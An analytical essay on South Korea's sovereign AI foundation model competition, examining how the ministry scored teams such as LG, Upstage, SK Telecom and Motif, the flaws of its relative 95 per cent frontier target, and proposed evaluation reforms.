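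Fifteen groups applied. In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage (Kan, Wang and Patel, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, 2026). The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and ratings by 49 experienced AI users for 25. LG came first with 90.2 points, compared with an average of 79.7 (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026).

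These points do not measure how close LG was to the frontier. Thirteen widely used tests were worth 20 of the 40 benchmark points, and LG earned 14.4 of them, or 72 per cent. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reports that LG averaged 72 on these tests. The ministry therefore seems to have scaled the raw average to 20 points without dividing by another model's score. If so, a frontier model would also have lost points.

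Another 10 benchmark points came from tests chosen to suit each team's own aims, and both LG and Upstage got full marks. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry agreed these tests with the teams and checked that the tests did not favour anyone. They are a reasonable way to find out whether a team did what it promised, but they can't measure distance from a common frontier.

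Two teams left the competition. NC AI finished last, and the ministry disqualified Naver for using ready-made image and sound encoders, which convert pictures and audio into a form the main model can process. Kan and colleagues say that the encoders came from Alibaba's Qwen models and that the rules had been unclear. The ministry maintained that its guidelines had included examples, and Naver said it could have used its own encoders.

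Whether or not that decision was right, a relative target needs a rule like this. Without one, a team could download the best open-weight model, train it a little further and reach a high percentage almost at once. The percentage would then be a poor measure of what Korean developers could build. The ministry later filled one of the empty places with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

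### The second round

For the second evaluation, the ministry replaced the 13 common tests with Artificial Analysis' index and added a panel of 185 members of the public. On 18 August 2026 it announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would continue and that Motif was out. It held back the individual scores until Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results:

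| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA's own tests | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

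The maximum score for each part is a poor guide to how much that part affected the gaps between teams. The experts could award up to 35 points, but their highest and lowest scores were only 2.4 points apart. The start-up heads could award up to 15, and their highest and lowest scores were 3.2 points apart, so they did more to separate the teams. NIA's tests hardly separated them, with every team scoring between 85 and 89 per cent of the maximum.

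The ministry divided the index score by four to get points, so only a model that scored 100 could have earned all 25. Fable 5, with 60, would have earned 15. Motif's 16.4-point lead over LG on the index shrank to 4.1 points in the total.

A relative score would have widened that lead by an amount that depends on the comparator. If the ministry had given full marks for matching Fable 5, Motif would still have finished last, but only about half a point behind LG. If it had given full marks for matching GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June with 51 points, LG would have finished last, about 0.7 points behind Motif. The two teams would have tied if full marks had required a score of about 56. The 95 per cent target left the choice of comparator open, and that choice could have decided which team lost its funding.

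#### Whether Motif should have lost

Motif came fourth because of the user ratings. On the other three parts alone, it would have been second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been last. The public panel made no difference by itself, as Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said in Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026). Without the panel's 10 points, Motif would still have been fourth.

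Motif argued that users who knew which company had made each model might favour famous names. Kan and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that nobody knows what tasks the users tried. The ministry asked users to judge the quality of the models' output rather than the design of the websites, according to Kim (2026) in *Ministry of Science and ICT Reveals Reasons for Motif's Rejection*.

Fame probably isn't the whole explanation. Upstage is also a start-up, yet the public gave it an average of 3.6 out of 5, close to LG's 3.8 and well above Motif's 2.9. The start-up heads, who presumably know the industry better than most people, gave Upstage 3.6 and Motif 2.8. But the released scores don't show whether Motif's model gave worse answers, ran more slowly or came with a worse website, and only worse answers would be a fault in the model.

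Fifteen of the experts' 35 points were for a team's contribution to the wider industry and its plans for future contributions, so a team's total can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what its model can do. A ministry has good reason to care about these contributions, and Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*, reports that no team objected to the final criteria before the evaluation.

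#### Training for the index

Some people in the industry suspected instead that Motif's public score was too high. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* (서, 2026) reports a claim that AfterQuery, an American data company, approached the Korean teams around July and offered data and methods for raising scores on particular benchmarks. The report doesn't establish that any team accepted.

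At the ministry's request, Artificial Analysis investigated and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. This is evidence against training on leaked answers, but much weaker evidence against training on similar tasks, because the firm sees only a model's answers and not its training data.

Motif came first on the public index and last on NIA's confidential tests, as one would expect if it had trained its model for the index. But NIA's tests also cover Korean and safety, which the index does not, and Motif scored only 0.1 points below LG on them. Kan and colleagues argue that a 10-point lead on the index has almost always meant a real improvement in ability. A sceptic would have to discount a large part of Motif's index score to rank its model below the other three.

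### How close the teams came

Nothing the ministry has published shows a team reaching 95 per cent. The index scores allow a rough check, because Artificial Analysis had tested frontier models on nearly the same version two months earlier:

| Model | Index score | Relative to Claude Fable 5 (60) | Relative to GLM-5.2 (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47.4 | 79% | 93% |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 37.4 | 62% | 73% |
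| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 35.0 | 58% | 69% |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31.0 | 52% | 61% |

On this index, every team missed the target by a wide margin if the comparator was the best public model. Under the most lenient reading of the call, the comparator is GPT-5.4. The percentages are then the same as in the last column, and Motif would have missed narrowly. All the percentages are approximate because parts of the index have no natural zero.

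South Korea's target was also extremely hard to meet. On this index, no open-weight developer in the world met it in June 2026, as even the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was at 85 per cent of Fable 5. A programme can miss such a target and still succeed. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million in total, and they rank the model above the best American open-weight models of the time.

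The ministry said when it announced the results that the gap between the Korean models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) gives as evidence that Epoch AI had listed all four Korean models as notable and that all four had reached at least 31 on the index, but neither fact measures a change in the gap. Better evidence for the claim is that the best Korean model's rank among open-weight models rose from seventh in January to fourth in August. The seventh-place model was LG's, and the fourth-place model was Motif's, which the ministry eliminated.

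Comparing scores between rounds reveals little about progress. LG's total fell from 90.2 to 69.0 between January and August, and its index score fell from 32 to 31, although it had built a larger model. The ministry had changed the evaluation, and Artificial Analysis had revised the index. The slide that put LG at 88 per cent of the leader in 2025 used different scores from either of these, so its fall to 52 per cent reflects both faster progress at the frontier and harder tests. To separate the two effects, NIA would need to run EXAONE 4.0, both K-EXAONE models and the frontier models of each date on the same tests.

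### From the frontier to open-weight rivals

When the five teams presented their first models in December 2025, LG's model reached 104 per cent of the benchmark performance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, both open-weight, according to The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*. This figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that LG had already beaten the 95 per cent target.

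It had not, because those rivals were well below the frontier. In tests CAISI published the same month, gpt-oss scored on average 81 per cent as high as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released within days of it. A model that scored 104 per cent as high as gpt-oss on those tests would score about 84 per cent as high as GPT-5. LG used other tests and a second rival, so 84 per cent is not an estimate for K-EXAONE, but it shows how much the choice of comparator can change the figure.

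Upstage made a similar choice. The Asia Business Daily's *"National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance* reports that Upstage's first model matched DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and agent tasks and gpt-oss in general knowledge and coding. If Upstage used the original R1, that model was nearly a year old.

By 2026 the teams were describing their goals in several different ways:

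| Who | Stated goal or result | Comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry, June 2025 | At least 95% of performance | Global models from the past six months |
| LG, before the second round | Able to compete | Latest leading open-weight models |
| LG, after the second round | Equal or better | Models of the same size |
| Upstage, June 2026 | Over 50 on the index by summer, 60 by the end of the year | None |
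| SK Telecom, August 2026 | Average on 14 tests up by 32.2 points | Its own previous model |

The goals from before the second round come from The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*, and the later ones come from 안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. The goals suit different purposes. Comparing models of equal size helps somebody with a fixed number of chips, for example, but a country could meet LG's later goal while falling further behind the largest models.

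A company's progress over its own earlier model is the least useful measure of its gap to the frontier. SK Telecom also reported a gain of about 83.9 percentage points over its earlier model on tests of long texts and agent work. On a 100-point scale, the earlier model would have to have scored about 16 or less, so the figure is more likely a relative increase.

Upstage's goal is a fixed score of 60 by the end of the year, but Artificial Analysis can change how hard that score is to reach. In June Upstage's chief executive said that an intermediate model had passed 40. The model Upstage submitted scored 37.4 in August, on criteria that Artificial Analysis had announced in late June. Version 5.0 made the index harder in October. The best model in the world had 58 points that month, so reaching 60 would mean beating the October frontier.

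The government has also changed what it compares the models with. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the project aimed to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used around the world. Reaching the frontier is now the goal of a separate programme, due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). The Korea Herald describes its aim as a model "on par with global frontier models", which is at least as demanding as the 95 per cent target but no more precise.

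There is a good argument for this division. Bae wrote in September that industry does not always need a huge frontier model, and that cost, speed and security matter too (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A publicly funded model also has to beat free open-weight models, though some of these come with conditions. Kan and colleagues note, for example, that companies earning more than $20 million a year from selling access to models must negotiate with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3.

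But the change came after the results had made the old target look unreachable. A ministry that can choose a weaker comparator after seeing the scores can always report success. Its reports would be more convincing if it kept publishing the original percentage alongside the new one and explained why the new one is the better guide to policy.

#### Models from other countries

The ministry has made a third comparison, saying that Motif 3 was the best model from outside the United States and China. Upstage's chief executive made a similar comparison in June, citing 39 points for France's Mistral and 37 for Canada's Cohere.

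Comparing South Korea with countries of similar means is a fair way to test whether it spent its money well, but all of their models could be far behind the frontier, so the comparison is a weak measure of that gap. Mistral and Cohere are also companies that sell their models commercially rather than state programmes, so their scores don't show whether France or Canada has met any official goal.

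### What a relative target does well and badly

A target such as 95 per cent is easy to understand, and it requires a programme to keep up with the frontier. If South Korea had asked its teams to match a particular model from June 2025, they could have met that goal in 2026 while falling further behind. The target also gives a ministry a number for ranking the teams. Dividing every team's score by the same comparator doesn't change their order on a single test, so the comparator affects the ranking only when the ministry adds the result to other scores, as with LG and Motif.

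The target is harder to meet when frontier scores are rising quickly. Suppose the frontier on a new test rises steadily from 50 to 60 points in six months. The target is then 57 points, which the frontier passed less than two months earlier, so a team would have to be less than two months behind to meet it. That can be almost impossible. On an older, nearly saturated test, where the leader has gone from 96 to 98 per cent, the target is about 93 per cent. The frontier may have passed that level years ago, so meeting the target can be almost automatic.

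That gives teams a reason to prefer old tests, and the ministry agrees its criteria with the teams. The ministry calls its approach a "moving target" because it revises the goals every six months. Both the comparator and the tests change. Percentages from different rounds could be compared if only the comparator changed, but when the tests change too, nobody can tell whether a team caught up or was given easier tests.

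Averaging creates a larger problem. A model that scores 105 per cent of the frontier on nine tests and 5 per cent on the tenth has an average relative score of exactly 95 per cent. If the tenth test covers medical safety or network defence, the average hides the most important result. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores in mathematics and hacking is a milder, real example.

A model can also meet a relative target without being good enough to use. If the best model in the world completes 20 per cent of a set of tasks, a national model meets the 95 per cent target by completing 19 per cent. If the best model gets drug doses right 90 per cent of the time, a national model meets the target at 85.5 per cent, which no hospital should accept.

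When funding depends on a public index, teams have an incentive to train for it. 이승현 (Lee Seung-hyun), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, warns that giving a foreign leaderboard too much weight would direct the national budget towards scoring well on it. He proposes using such an index only as a pass mark or giving it a weight of 20 to 30 per cent, as reported in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). The second option would not have required a change, because the index already had a weight of 25 per cent in the second round.

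### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest protection against misleading averages is a minimum score in each domain. A ministry could require 95 per cent on average and at least 80 per cent in every domain, and count anything above 100 per cent as 100 so that a lead in one domain can't offset a shortfall in another.

If a model must reach a minimum score in every domain, good models will sometimes fail by chance. A model whose true ability is one standard error above the minimum in each of eight domains has an 84 per cent chance of passing each one, but only about a 25 per cent chance of passing all eight if the errors are independent. To reduce such failures, the ministry would need to use longer tests, allow a second attempt after a narrow failure, or set the minimum scores well below the level it wants.

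A relative score, like a claim of parity, needs a large test. If the frontier model answers about 80 per cent of questions correctly, measuring a relative score of 95 per cent to within two points would take roughly 5,000 questions, with one attempt at each. A ministry that can't run a test this large should treat 93 and 97 per cent as the same result.

Keeping tests private makes it harder to train models specifically to pass them. South Korea has started work on such tests. In July 2025 the ministry and NIA announced 2.4 billion won (about $1.7 million) for new Korean evaluation data, because most existing tests relied on English. That is about 6 per cent of the 40 billion won the ministry has budgeted for each remaining team's computing, so cost is a weak reason not to do more.

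NIA's present tests are secret, but all four models got similar marks on them, so a future version needs harder questions. The published scores also cover only the Korean teams. To calculate a relative score, NIA would have to run frontier models on the same questions, and doing so would gradually make the questions less secret. It could use part of the set for a single round and then publish it, so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

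Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom on NIA's tests (732.4 against 728.7) but received fewer points (13.3 against 13.4). Weighting some subjects more heavily than others could explain this, and a ministry should publish such weights before the test.

The models used for comparison need to be named and dated. Before each round, a ministry could list three closed models and three open-weight models, with their exact versions and settings, and run them alongside the national ones. The list would be slightly out of date by the time the results came out, and a provider might withdraw a closed model before the next round. A second percentage, measured against the best model available on the day of the test, would show how much the frontier had moved since the list was made. The new programme will need this even more. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that "today's frontier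 and next year's frontier are different", and asked the government to state clearly what it wants to achieve.

User tests could hide the names of the models. *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수* (이, 2026) reported on 24 November 2026 that this was increasingly likely for the third round, which should produce two finalists in February 2027. The government had not confirmed it, but preparations for the necessary computing had begun. Blind tests need a common website for all the models, which removes any advantage a team has earned by building a better product. A ministry that cares about both the models and the products should test the models blind and the finished services with their names shown, and publish separate scores. Lee Seung-hyun suggests replacing general impressions of usefulness with measurements such as response time, running cost and results in actual workplaces.

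For critical tasks, a ministry should set an absolute threshold rather than one relative to the frontier. A model for hospitals, for example, might have to avoid dangerous errors in 999 of 1,000 test cases. Specialists would have to write and check the cases, and a strict threshold might mean that no model qualifies. The programme might then miss its deadline, but the hospital would know that none of the models tested was safe enough to use.

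South Korea already treats one such subject separately. In August 2026 it took applications for a project to build a security model, and a group led by SK Telecom and Upstage competed with one led by Naver Cloud and LG, according to Money Today's *'Let's Create a K-Mythos'… Security-Focused Foundation Model Battle Between SKT and Naver* (2026). The nickname "K-Mythos" again defines success by a foreign model. A list of attacks that the model must help Korean defenders detect and stop would be a better target, because it wouldn't change when Anthropic releases its next model.
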